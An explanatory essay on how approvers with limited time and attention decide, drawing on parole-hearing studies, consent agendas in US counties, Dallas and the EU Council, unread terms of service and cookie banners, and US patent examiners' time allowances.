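In Israeli parole hearings, approval took more work than refusal. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. Rulings in the prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes and ran to 90 written words on average, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, in three sessions separated by two food breaks. They ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of each session and almost never by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%.

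Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Of the rulings they count as rejections, 48.4% were postponements, with a new hearing about a month later on average. A good part of what became known as the "hungry judge" effect may therefore have been delay rather than refusal.

One of two other explanations critics have found for the pattern is the order of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) reports the reply that the decline remained after controlling for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but points out that the reply did not say whether the decline was still as large.

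The other explanation is scheduling. Glöckner tested it by simulating a judge who never tires and makes no mistakes. This judge has a rough time limit for each session and doesn't start a case that looks likely to exceed it. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit at the end of a session. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit but only 12% of the favourable ones. The long cases move to the start of the next session and raise the favourable share there. The share of favourable rulings fell about as steeply in the simulation as in the real data, although the order of the simulated cases was random.

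Glöckner's simulation assumes that judges can guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew no details of it in advance. Without this foresight, the decline disappeared unless Glöckner also dropped the last 5% of cases, as the original study had done, and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly. He also doubts that tiredness could produce so large an effect. A joint replication by 23 laboratories found practically no effect of mental depletion. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) doubts that the hungry-judge effect is valid and objects to using it as an argument for AI in law.

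Newer data from the same parole setting show a smaller decline. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, examined 804 rulings on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share granted fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, or by 1.4 percentage points with each additional case since the last break. Prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained after the researchers controlled for this, and the other characteristics they checked did not vary significantly with position. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. Two of the four authors worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. Still, a moderate drift towards refusal now seems more likely than the original collapse to zero or no effect.

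The judges had also postponed 779 of the 2,360 cases that Meier and colleagues collected, for what the researchers class as administrative reasons, and postponements became more frequent later in a session. Of the 804 rulings the researchers analysed, 58% were grants, so the judges still granted more often than they refused, even though they shifted towards refusal. Likewise, when 85% of proposals are good and λ = 2, the approver in the worked example still approves 62% of the pile, although a high enough attention cost would lead the approver to refuse all of it.

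### Who gets the blame

People can see a parole judge's mistake when a released prisoner commits a crime, but not when the judge refuses parole to someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Judges therefore have a reason to refuse when they are unsure, besides the shorter paperwork. Meier and colleagues find that such refusals may also harm the public. They estimate, imprecisely, that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points. If that is roughly right, some of the refusals late in a session led to more crime, though no one would blame the judge for it.

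Suppose that in the original pile, where 95% of proposals are good, the approver's superiors punish bad approvals so severely that each one feels like −30 instead of −10, and that they ignore wrongful refusals. Approving an unread proposal is now worth −0.55 to the approver on average. Without the punishment, the approver would approve everything above λ = 9.3. With it, the approver keeps reading between 9.3 and about 31, as the superiors presumably intended. Above that, the approver is so overloaded that they refuse all proposals, good and bad.

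Lindbeck and Weibull reach similar conclusions about pay. In their model, an investor hires an agent to study projects and decide whether to invest, but cannot observe how hard the agent works. The agent rejects every project without studying it if the salary for not investing is too high compared with the pay after an investment, and invests without studying anything if that salary is too low. A salary plus an option to buy shares later at today's price also leads the agent to invest without study, because the agent gains if the investment succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

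In their model, the best contract for a risk-neutral agent therefore includes penalties for bad investments as well as bonuses for good ones. The harshest penalty is withholding the agent's salary, so the salary must be large enough that the agent would mind losing it. Few approvers in public offices have a contract like this. More often, perhaps, an impatient applicant complains about delay at once, while the harm from a bad approval appears years later and is attributed to someone else. This gives the approver a reason to say yes, even if the office's official policy is to be cautious.

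### When more proposals should mean more approvals

For an approver who must answer, quality, work and blame can all go into one sum. Approval is the better unread answer if

share of good proposals × benefit − share of bad proposals × harm + extra work of refusing + extra blame for refusing > 0,

where benefit and harm are what the approver feels, including any credit or punishment for approving. If the sum is positive and proposals multiply while the attention budget stays the same, approval should become the default. If it is negative, refusal should. An approver who does not have to answer will build up a backlog instead, unless there is a deadline, and then the legal meaning of silence settles the matter whatever the sum.

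An outsider can check much of this without knowing λ, by timing approvals and refusals, finding out what happens to unanswered requests, and looking up whether the last person to lose a job over a decision had approved a bad proposal or delayed a good one. The share of good proposals is harder to establish, because it can't be determined from the approver's own files.

Where the conditions favour approval, approvers who receive more proposals should spend less time on each and catch a smaller share of planted faults. Their approval rate should eventually rise towards 100%, but in the worked example it first dips slightly, so a small change in it means little. The prediction fails if an approver who was still reading proposals at the original volume catches the same share of planted faults after the volume doubles, without additional help.

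## What happens to the items on a consent agenda?

A consent agenda is a list of items that a board adopts together in one vote without discussion. Many city councils, school boards and county boards use one to get through routine business. Members approve everything on the list by saying nothing, so refusing an item takes more work than approving it, because a member with doubts has to speak up and take the board's time.

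### From the list to the vote

In San Joaquin County, California, the heads of county departments submit items to the Board of Supervisors, the county's governing body, and suggest where on the agenda each should go. A committee made up of the board's chair, the county's chief administrator, the county's lawyer and the clerk of the board then decides, so only one supervisor helps choose what the board will discuss. The San Joaquin County Grand Jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, described this arrangement in *County Board of Supervisor's Agendas* after investigating the board in 2012 and 2013. Jurors had attended the board's meetings and noticed that it seemed to discuss fewer items than city councils did. They found no law or policy that determined which items belonged on the consent agenda.

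The board passes the items on the list in a single vote, except for any that the chair pulls, or takes off the list for separate discussion. Members of the public can ask the chair to pull an item. The chair explained this procedure aloud early in each meeting, but neither the printed agenda nor the county's website mentioned it.

### Three Californian counties

The jury counted the items on all the board's agendas for 2012, leaving out closed sessions. Of 664 items, 606 were on consent, 35 were discussions or presentations, and 23 were public hearings. The jury counted all the appointments at a meeting as one item, so the board made more than 664 separate decisions. The jury reported that 11 of the 31 meetings had no discussion item, but its appendix lists 12, perhaps because the jury left out a January meeting whose only item was a public hearing. It made the same count for two neighbouring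 counties for comparison.

| County | Meetings | Consent items | Share on consent | Discussion items | Discussion items per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Joaquin | 31 | 606 | 91% | 35 | 1.1 |
| Sacramento | 23 | 927 | 85% | 86 | 3.7 |
| Stanislaus | 36 | 499 | 86% | 58 | 1.6 |

The two boards put fairly similar shares of their items on consent, but Sacramento's had consent lists twice as long as San Joaquin's and discussed over three times as many items per meeting. The jury conceded that the counties might simply have had different business. It also found that San Joaquin's board complied with state law and its own policies, but still thought the board should look for more items to discuss.

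If a board has a fixed amount of attention for its meetings, a longer consent list should not bring more discussion. The jury's appendices allow a rough test. In San Joaquin, the seven agendas with 28 or more consent items had consent lists twice as long as the other 24, but both groups averaged 1.1 discussion items. In Sacramento, the eight agendas with 50 or more consent items averaged 3.75 discussion items and the other 15 averaged 3.7. In Stanislaus, the 12 agendas with 16 or more consent items averaged slightly more discussion items than the rest, 1.9 compared with 1.5.

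This fits a fixed budget but is weak evidence for one. Of San Joaquin's seven long agendas, three had no discussion items and two had three each. With so few meetings and so much variation, the true average for long agendas could easily be about one item higher or lower than for the others. If it were one item higher, discussion would have doubled along with the list. The jury also counted items rather than the time spent on them, and the supervisors may have read the consent items at home. The committee chose the discussion items before the meeting, so a steady number may reflect the committee's habits more than the board's attention.

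### Dallas

Dallas's city administration prepares the agenda under the direction of the City Manager, according to the City of Dallas' *Agendas, Minutes & Digital Audio Recordings*. The City of Dallas' *Minutes of the Dallas City Council* (2025) for 10 December list 73 consent items. Two were dropped before the vote, council members pulled five, and the other 66 passed unanimously in one vote. The City of Dallas' *Annotated Council Agenda* (2025) lists 12 more items for individual consideration. Excluding zoning cases and public hearings, a single vote settled 66 of 84 items, or 79%. Ten zoning cases also went through on a separate consent list.

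That meeting seems to have been typical. An unsigned web page, *Dallas / City Council*, combines the city's voting data with its meeting videos for 2024 to 2026 and also finds that about four-fifths of items pass on consent. Unanimous votes outnumbered contested ones by 37 to 1. The council spent about ten times as long on an item with four or more votes against it as on a unanimous one.

Some of the items that passed without discussion were large. In December they included a contract worth up to $47 million for police and fire dispatch software. In January, according to the City of Dallas' *Minutes of the Dallas City Council* (2026), 29 items passed together, including a subsidy of up to $10 million for a property developer. Members pulled five other items at that meeting, none of which added more than $225,000 in spending. Focusing on the smaller contracts could still be a sensible use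 of attention if they were less predictable. Four of the five passed unanimously. The fifth, more money for a food distribution contract, would have passed that day if nobody had pulled it. Instead, the council postponed it for six weeks so that staff could confirm reimbursements.

Consent agendas also include contested items. The December agenda included a proposal to suspend the city's Racial Equity Plan and adopt a different framework. Councilmember Mendelsohn asked to take it separately, nobody objected, and it passed with Mendelsohn voting against. The agenda also included a $10 million contract to rehouse homeless people. Mendelsohn had already postponed it to January, but the council voted 10 to 5 to consider it at once. It then voted 12 to 3 to take the contract off the consent agenda, and approved it 14 to 1 after a debate in which the head of the organisation receiving the money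 spoke at a member's request. Pulling these two items did not stop either of them, but it led to a debate and let opponents record a vote.

All 15 members of the Dallas council can ask to pull an item, but Mendelsohn accounted for nine of the ten removals at these two meetings. The chance of catching a fault depends heavily on whether the others read the list too. Suppose that each member who reads it has a 10% chance of noticing a fault in a consent item. The chance that at least one member notices is 79% if all 15 read independently, but only 10% if one member does all the reading. Yet each member can reasonably hope that a colleague will do the work.

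### The Council of the European Union

EU laws need the agreement of the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member states, but most of the work happens before the ministers meet. According to *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?* (Häge, 2008), a working party of national officials discusses each proposal from the European Commission. If the officials agree completely, the proposal goes to a senior committee as an "I" item, which the committee passes on to the ministers without discussion. If they disagree, the committee discusses it as a "II" item. The main senior committee is Coreper, made up of the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels or their deputies.

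Once officials agree at either level, the proposal becomes an "A" item, and the ministers adopt all the A items together at the start of a meeting. If the officials can't agree, it becomes a "B" item, which the ministers discuss. Coreper also deals with its own "I" items as a group, but can take one out. On 27 November 2024, Coreper approved the whole list except item 50, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024).

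The ministers who adopt an A item don't need to know anything about its subject. Legally there is only one Council, so agriculture ministers can adopt an asylum law if theirs is the next meeting. *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) covers 1,154 legislative decisions from 2010 to 2021. Agriculture and fisheries ministers handled 20% of them, although only 12% concerned agriculture or fisheries. Part of the difference arises because ministers can adopt laws outside their field, and part because other subjects, such as the internal market, overlap with farming.

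For years, textbooks said that ministers were involved in only 10% to 15% of Council decisions. The figure came from a 1997 book by Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace, who called it hearsay, and it reportedly originated with a member of Coreper. Häge instead used Council documents to trace 180 legal acts from 2003 through every level. Ministers made the final decision on the substance of 35%, senior committees on 22% and working parties on 43%. Ministers discussed 48% at some point, while 31% were never discussed above the working party.

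Häge's method matters because ministers may have already argued over an A item. They often agree on the substance at one meeting, lawyers and translators then finalise the text, and ministers adopt it at a later meeting without further discussion. In Häge's sample, ministers decided 63 acts but formally adopted only four at the meeting where they took the decision. The other 176 acts in the sample all passed as A items. Ministers had discussed almost half of all the acts, but someone who looked only at the final vote would conclude that they had approved 98% without discussion.

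The count probably also overstates the ministers' role somewhat. Häge classifies whole files, and officials will have settled most of the issues in a file before it reaches the ministers. The ministers' discussion may be only an exchange of views. The sample also leaves out non-binding acts and much foreign policy.

Häge's data provide a better test of limited attention than the county agendas do. Across eight policy areas, the share of acts that ministers decided was 1.4 percentage points lower for each additional act. Häge excluded general and foreign affairs, where much of the important business was outside the sample. Ministers decided 22 of 37 acts (59%) in the four least busy areas and 40 of 126 (32%) in the four busiest.

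Häge suggests that ministers with little time for EU business become more selective as legislation increases. But the evidence covers only eight policy areas, and they differ in more than workload. Governments may have accepted EU control over farming long ago while still fighting over employment law, which would send more employment files to ministers. Ministers with few laws to discuss still have to meet at least once every six months, and officials need something to put on the agenda.

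In the worked examples, an overloaded approver chose which proposals to read, but in the Council, officials largely make that choice for the ministers, who may not even know that the Commission has made a proposal. Häge (2011), in *Politicising Council Decision-making*, argues that officials send a file up to ministers when they fear being blamed for a wrong decision. A stronger European Parliament should increase this fear, because it brings new issues and public attention to a file. In about 6,000 legislative decisions from 1980 to 2007, ministers were more likely to decide a file themselves where the legal procedure gave Parliament more power. If Häge is right, officials sort files more cautiously when they expect outsiders to notice their mistakes, and private negotiations with Parliament would weaken this effect.

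More recent figures cover only parts of the process. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative transparency approach* (2019) proposed that ministers should normally endorse the Council's opening position in negotiations with Parliament, unless the member state in the chair thought this would make lawmaking less efficient. In 2022 the number of negotiating positions doubled, and the Council reported particular growth in those that ministers adopted. Officials still approve most outcomes at the end of negotiations. According to the Council's *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2026), it published the outcome of negotiations on 44 files in 2025, in 43 cases after Coreper had endorsed it. This evidence doesn't update Häge's 35%, but it suggests that ministers now have more say at the start of negotiations than at the end.

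### Scrutiny before the meeting

Defenders of consent lists argue that the real examination happens earlier, among staff and in committees. In June 2025, for example, Coreper discussed the Council's position for negotiations on a European defence industry programme, and ten member states added a joint statement. The representatives then agreed to bring the item back on 23 June for approval without discussion (Council of the European Union, 2025). Anyone who saw only the later agenda might have taken the item for a formality.

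Philadelphia's council also settles most disagreements before it votes. WHYY's *Three big things we learned from Pew's report on Councilmanic prerogative* reported that the council had defeated only one of more than 1,300 bills since 2008. The research organisation Pew explained that members usually work out their differences in committee and sponsors often withdraw or substantially change controversial bills. The surveillance court's draft applications worked similarly.

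Pew also found a less reassuring reason for the agreement, which is that Philadelphia's members customarily defer to the colleague whose district a land-use bill affects. Of 730 such bills, 726 passed without opposition. Members once supported a ban on new medical offices in two districts, meant to keep out methadone clinics, even though it would push the clinics into other districts, including their own. In these cases, one or two members had already made the decision, often in private, and the rest of the council added very little. An approver who relies on earlier scrutiny therefore needs to know who did it and whether they considered the effects on everyone else.

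Critics complain that officials and board members use consent agendas to avoid scrutiny altogether. In City Ethics' *Misuse of Consent Agendas*, Robert Wechsler quotes a grand jury's criticism of the school board in Broward County, Florida. Members made informal decisions at workshops and retreats, then ratified them through the consent agenda. The jury said this let the board direct wasteful spending to friends and supporters without accountability. The board had to debate only expenditures over $1 million. In Broward, too, members decided before the formal vote, but their earlier discussions were part of the problem.

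Wechsler adds that a single vote on a long list lets members avoid declaring conflicts of interest they would have to declare if an item came up separately. A scandal over lane closures on the George Washington Bridge led the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey to create an oversight committee, and the authority eventually gave up its consent agenda. Its board began to handle matters such as leases in public, with a roll-call vote and a question about conflicts.

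### What belongs on the list

Guidance on consent agendas is meant to keep important matters off them and to make it easy to remove an item included by mistake. MRSC, a non-profit that serves local governments in Washington State, advises in *Understanding the Consent Agenda in Local Government Meetings* that minutes, payroll, permits, committee appointments and routine contracts are suitable. A board can also include a major proposal that it has already examined at length and only needs to approve formally. Audit reports, the annual budget and major policy decisions should always stay off the list. MRSC also warns against writing vague descriptions and listing so many items that members struggle to spot the ones that need attention.

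Portland, Oregon's draft resolution, *Outline decision-making criteria for the designation of Council meeting items*, would place routine business on the consent agenda, along with anything a council committee had approved unanimously. The Council President could still add other items, and the criteria would not be binding. The committee rule relies on earlier scrutiny, as the EU Council's A items do. It has the same weakness as the Philadelphia practice, because a unanimous committee may have examined a proposal thoroughly or merely deferred to one member.

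Wechsler would set much stricter limits, excluding contracts, grants and permits above about $5,000, which would have kept the Dallas dispatch contract off the list. Wechsler would also have the chair ask whether everyone had read and understood every item, and if even one member had not, the board would take up the items individually. This would make the vote an informed one, but large boards would rarely meet the standard. If each of 15 members had a 90% chance of having read everything, all of them would have done so only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the board would have to discuss dozens of routine items separately and would have less time for the important ones. An advantage of the dollar limit is that people can apply it without reading an item closely.

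MRSC puts more weight on the right to remove items from the consent agenda. It recommends that any member be allowed to remove an item without a second or a vote, and for any reason, including a wish to vote against it. San Joaquin's rule was weaker because it left the decision to the chair, who also sat on the committee that had put the item on the list. When every member has the right, one who reads the agenda closely can have an item removed even if the majority would prefer to move on.

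MRSC advises the board to review its criteria for the consent agenda if members keep pulling items from it. If nobody ever pulls anything, a clerk could test whether members are reading the items by putting a wrong total in one and seeing whether anyone asks about it before the vote.

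## Why do people accept terms of service they have not read?

Consumers are also approving a proposal when they accept terms of service. The company that sells the software or runs the website writes the terms, and the consumer must accept all of them or go without. A council member, by contrast, can pull one item off a consent agenda. In the United States, clicking "I agree" is normally enough to bind consumers, even if they haven't read the terms. Each decision is small, but consumers face a great many of them.

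### How long reading would take

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. A typical policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Audience figures for March 2008 suggested that people visited about 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home, which McDonald and Cranor converted to 1,462 sites a year after allowing for repeat visits. Reading all their policies would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, compared with the 72 minutes or so that people then spent online each day.

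The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate because Nielsen, which supplied the figures, did not count sites over a whole year. The factors 0.66 and 0.74 are based on how much people's weekly visits overlapped within a month, and the overlap across a year is probably greater. Lower and higher inputs give results from 181 to 304 hours. Skimming would still take 154 hours, judging by how long volunteers needed to find a company's address at the end of a policy. Even a third of the main estimate would be 81 hours, or about two working weeks, excluding the time needed to read terms of service. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, quotes Cranor, who studies these policies professionally, as saying that she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

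### Who opens the licence

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), in its final 2014 version, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the software's licence agreement before buying, and most of those read only a small part of it. Browsing data would miss anyone who read the licence while installing the program, but most buyers have presumably paid by then.

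In the 2009 working paper, which covered fewer companies, Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of products that might seem suspicious, such as free software. That fits the theory, since shoppers had more reason to worry in these cases, but hardly any of them looked even then.

### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Perhaps most consumers don't need to read the terms because a few careful ones do it for them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this argument in 1979, and legal scholars call it the informed-minority hypothesis. A seller cannot tell which customers read the contract, so it has to offer everyone the same terms. If enough customers read them and would go to a competitor over a bad clause, the seller does better by leaving the clause out, which also benefits customers who don't read.

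Many scholars have used this argument against regulating the content of contracts, and judges have used it too. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case about a licence packed inside a software box, Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a restriction in the licence and wrote that competition among vendors is what protects consumers.

The hypothesis depends on how many readers there are. Suppose a seller makes a profit of m on each sale, and a fairer term would cost it c per sale. If a share r of buyers read the contract and all of them refuse to buy without the fairer term, the seller gains by offering it only if

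r × m > c.

If the seller makes $50 profit on each sale and two in every 1,000 buyers read the terms, it will offer the fairer term only when that term costs less than 10 cents per sale. If a third of buyers read the terms, it will offer any fairer term that costs up to about $17 per sale. Schwartz and Wilde used a third as the share of informed buyers in a numerical example about prices. They expected fewer people to compare contract terms, because that takes more effort.

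Bakos and colleagues made a similar comparison with an actual term, a promise of maintenance and support. They estimated that offering it would cost a seller more than losing every customer who read the terms. This would probably be true even with a hundred times as many readers. So at least for software sold online, the readers probably could not have protected anyone else.

Legislators often respond to unfair contracts by making sellers display the terms more prominently. In a follow-up study, Marotta-Wurgler tracked 47,399 households shopping at 81 online software sellers, some of which displayed their licences much more prominently than others. Prominence made almost no difference to how many people read them. Those who did read were just as likely to buy when the licence was one-sided. This is a further problem for the informed-minority hypothesis, which depends on readers walking away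 from bad terms. The study must have had few readers to compare, though, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A prominent link helps consumers find a contract, but the hard part is reading and understanding several thousand words.

A single reader can have more influence by telling other people. *Blind Consent?* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011) describes how Facebook once changed its terms to keep its rights over posts that users had deleted. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed until a consumer blog publicised the change. More than 38,000 users then joined a protest group, and the US Federal Trade Commission investigated. This kind of scrutiny works best for companies that journalists and bloggers find interesting, and companies can try to prevent it. The licence for McAfee's antivirus software once banned customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent.

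### Giving away a first-born child

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how often people notice a planted clause by asking 543 communication students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child. That's Nonsense's *Social media users tricked into giving up firstborn child* describes the terms as based on LinkedIn's. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 93% agreed to them. In an earlier London stunt described by Sophos News (2016), a security firm got people to sign away their children for free Wi-Fi.

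At most 7% of the students refused because of the clause. Oeldorf-Hirsch told ScienceBlog that the result shows that "notice and choice", the practice of informing people about data collection and letting them decide, is broken. The result does show that the students didn't read the terms, but it is less clear that they were wrong not to. No court would have enforced the clause, and students who sign up for something as part of a university study can reasonably expect to come to no harm. A clause that harms people is likely to be duller, such as one that limits refunds or sends all disputes to private arbitration.

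### When not reading makes sense

McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at $4.48, a quarter of the average wage in 2008. At that rate, the ten minutes or so needed to read one policy at home were worth about 75 cents. Suppose that one policy in 50 contains something that would make the reader leave the site. Reading all 50 is worthwhile only if avoiding that policy saves the reader more than about $37. At work, where McDonald and Cranor valued an hour at $35.86, avoiding it would have to save more than about $300. Some clauses could do that much harm, but probably not many of the ones on recipe sites.

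Reading is also pointless if nothing in the contract could change the decision. Someone who needs a program for their job may prefer having it on bad terms to not having it at all. The value of approving, v in the earlier formulas, is then positive whatever the licence contains, so approving without reading is optimal even if reading takes very little effort. Reading would be worth more to consumers if they could bargain over individual clauses, because they could then act on what they found without giving up the product.

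Consumers may also rely on courts to throw out the worst terms, but this is only partly justified. Plaut and Bartlett note that US courts can refuse to enforce a term they find "unconscionable" but rarely do, because the requirements are hard to meet. Reputation may protect consumers better. Bakos and colleagues caution that licences are not necessarily unfair just because few people read them, since a seller with a reputation to protect may offer decent terms anyway.

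Not reading the terms can be sensible for each consumer but bad for consumers as a whole. Suppose a fairer term would be worth $1 to each customer and would cost the seller 50 cents per customer. If checking for the term takes $2 worth of time, no customer will check, so the seller has no reason to offer it. Everyone then goes without a term that is worth twice what it costs. Better judgment by consumers would not solve this, because none of them is making a mistake.

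### What non-readers believe

Plaut and Bartlett asked 182 American undergraduates how they deal with click-through agreements, and 147 called themselves non-readers. The most common reasons were that the agreements are too long, that they all say the same thing, that there is no choice but to accept, that they are unimportant or irrelevant, and that vendors are generally reputable. These reasons are close to what the economic theory predicts. A long agreement takes a lot of attention to read, and there is little to gain from reading it if all agreements are alike or people have to accept anyway.

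Many legal scholars had instead blamed limited cognition, meaning that people cannot cope with a complicated contract or would rather avoid the effort. To test what would change people's behaviour, Plaut and Bartlett built a simulated music website and presented its agreement in ways meant to counter common beliefs about such agreements, which led more people to read it. Shortening the agreement also improved their understanding and led more of them to reject it.

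Plaut and Bartlett take this as evidence against limited cognition as an explanation. The result with the short agreement is not quite conclusive, since people who struggle with complicated text would also do better with less of it. But it shows that some people who accept a long agreement would refuse the same deal if they could read about it quickly, so their acceptance of the long version is little evidence of whether they like the terms. The participants were students on an experimental site, and real shoppers who want a product may be less willing to refuse.

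Marotta-Wurgler's shoppers ignored licences even when they were easier to find, but Plaut and Bartlett's students responded to one that was easier to read. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help if the law limits how much people must read or requires sellers to put unusual terms first. People who think all agreements are the same may still not look at them.

### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often so that advertisers can track what the visitor does online. EU law requires consent for most of them, so European websites show many consent banners. To test how people respond to these banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, recruited Americans to install a browser extension that showed different banners on the sites they visited over a week and, where technically possible, carried out their choices.

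Participants accepted all cookies 61% of the time when they saw a neutral banner in their normal browsing, and took 7.34 seconds on average to deal with it. For the 53 sites a participant visited in a week, that would be about six and a half minutes, which the researchers value at $4. Many people closed the banner without choosing. Just over half of the participants thought closing it meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance.

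The experiment also tested whether more requests lead to more approvals. Half of the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other half at most once an hour. Farronato and colleagues found no significant difference in what the two groups chose. This is evidence against the idea that each extra request wears people down, although a week may be too short for that to happen. Another likely reason for the result is that most participants were not deciding site by site. On the neutral banner, only 31% varied their answers between websites. The others had nothing new to decide when another banner appeared, although it still took up their time.

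If most people give the same answer on every site, they could give it once in their browser. Farronato and colleagues estimate that this would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than even the best-designed banners, mainly because it saves time. Banning manipulative designs, such as a reject button hidden behind an extra click, would be worth about $0.60 a week compared with current American practice. In a newer version of the paper, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) report a smaller advantage, with browser controls improving welfare two and a half times as much as a ban on manipulative designs.

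### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something close to this as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Schöttle and Calabro (2025) describe the main provisions in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*. Under Article 88a, users could refuse cookies with one click, and a website could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Websites would not need consent for some low-risk purposes, such as counting their own visitors. Article 88b would let people state their choice once, in the browser, and websites other than media services would have to respect it.

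The waiting period matters because a website needs a user to consent only once. Suppose a user refuses nine times out of ten, and each answer is independent. A site that asks every month has a 72% chance of getting consent at least once in a year. With a six-month wait, it can ask only twice, and the chance falls to 19%. People with firm views would be harder to persuade by repeated asking, but a tired or hurried user might click the wrong button once and then not be asked again.

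The European Commission expected that half of private websites and 80% of public ones would no longer need a consent banner, according to Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025). Some of those websites already don't need one. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warned that websites would still profit from consent and would look for new ways to steer people towards it. Fewer than 15% of the 10,000 most popular European sites had banners that fully complied with existing rules. Schöttle and Calabro also doubted that banners would disappear, because websites must still tell visitors how they will use personal data before they start.

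The member states have since rejected the most ambitious part, the choice in the browser. On 21 October 2026, their representatives in Coreper agreed on the Council's position for negotiations with the European Parliament. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that they deleted Articles 88a and 88b, which contained that choice. The Council would keep the older ePrivacy rules but list six purposes that need no consent, including measuring a site's audience and measuring adverts that depend only on the page being viewed. After a refusal, a website would have to wait four months before asking again. In the example above, it could then ask three times a year, with a 27% chance of getting a yes.

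*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany and France had opposed the browser choice, warning that it would harm European businesses. Germany also thought three months was a long enough wait, and voted against the Council's position together with Austria and Estonia. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) called automated signals one of the few parts of the package that would simplify things for consumers. In September, 19 groups asked for Article 88b to be put back in (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

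None of these changes is law yet. Parliament must adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before it can negotiate with the Council. The Council's version would remove some banners, but people would still have to answer site by site where a website needs consent.

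## Do officials with less time per file approve more?

The US Patent Office pays its examiners to read applications, whereas nobody pays consumers to read terms of service. It sets how many hours each examiner gets per application and reduces them with each promotion, so researchers can see what the same person does with less time.

### How an examiner refuses a patent

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the applicant alone would have the right to make or sell. The law presumes that the application meets the requirements. An examiner must state a legal ground to refuse it, and must grant the patent if there is no ground they can find. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a ground therefore has to approve the application, even if unconvinced that the invention deserves a patent.

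Some grounds for rejection take much longer to establish than others. An examiner can tell from the application alone that an invention has no use or that the description leaves too much out. To show that the invention isn't new, the examiner has to search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for one that already covers it. Obviousness usually takes longest to establish, because the examiner may find parts of the invention in separate documents and must then explain why a skilled person in the field would have thought of combining them.

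According to Frakes and Wasserman, an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application. This includes reading it, searching, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. That is much longer than the three minutes for a search warrant, but an examiner can always search further for prior art. The Patent Office has left its time allowances largely unchanged since 1976, except that it added two hours per application in 2010. In a report the office commissioned that year, a junior examiner complained of "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right.

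### The same examiners with fewer hours

The time allowed per application depends on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts it by roughly 10% to 15%, presumably because the office expects better examiners to work faster. For a compound tool, an examiner at grade 7 gets 19.7 hours and one at grade 14 gets 10.2. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not get easier ones.

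Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They used staff lists to work out the grade that each of about 9,000 examiners held at the time of each decision. They then compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, because a difference between senior and junior examiners might only mean that generous examiners get promoted or stay longer.

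| Grade | Hours for an artificial intelligence application | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | Same, with years of service separated out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, can sign first decisions | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| 14, can sign all decisions | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

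Halving the time per file raised the grant rate by about 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the version of the analysis. In the simplest comparison, which gave the highest total, each promotion added about three points. The lowest total came from a small group of examiners who rose from grade 7 to grade 14 during the period.

Examiners granted 68% of applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a grade 7 examiner, the grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. On the same figures, about 46 of every 100 applications would fail at grade 7 and about 27 at grade 14.

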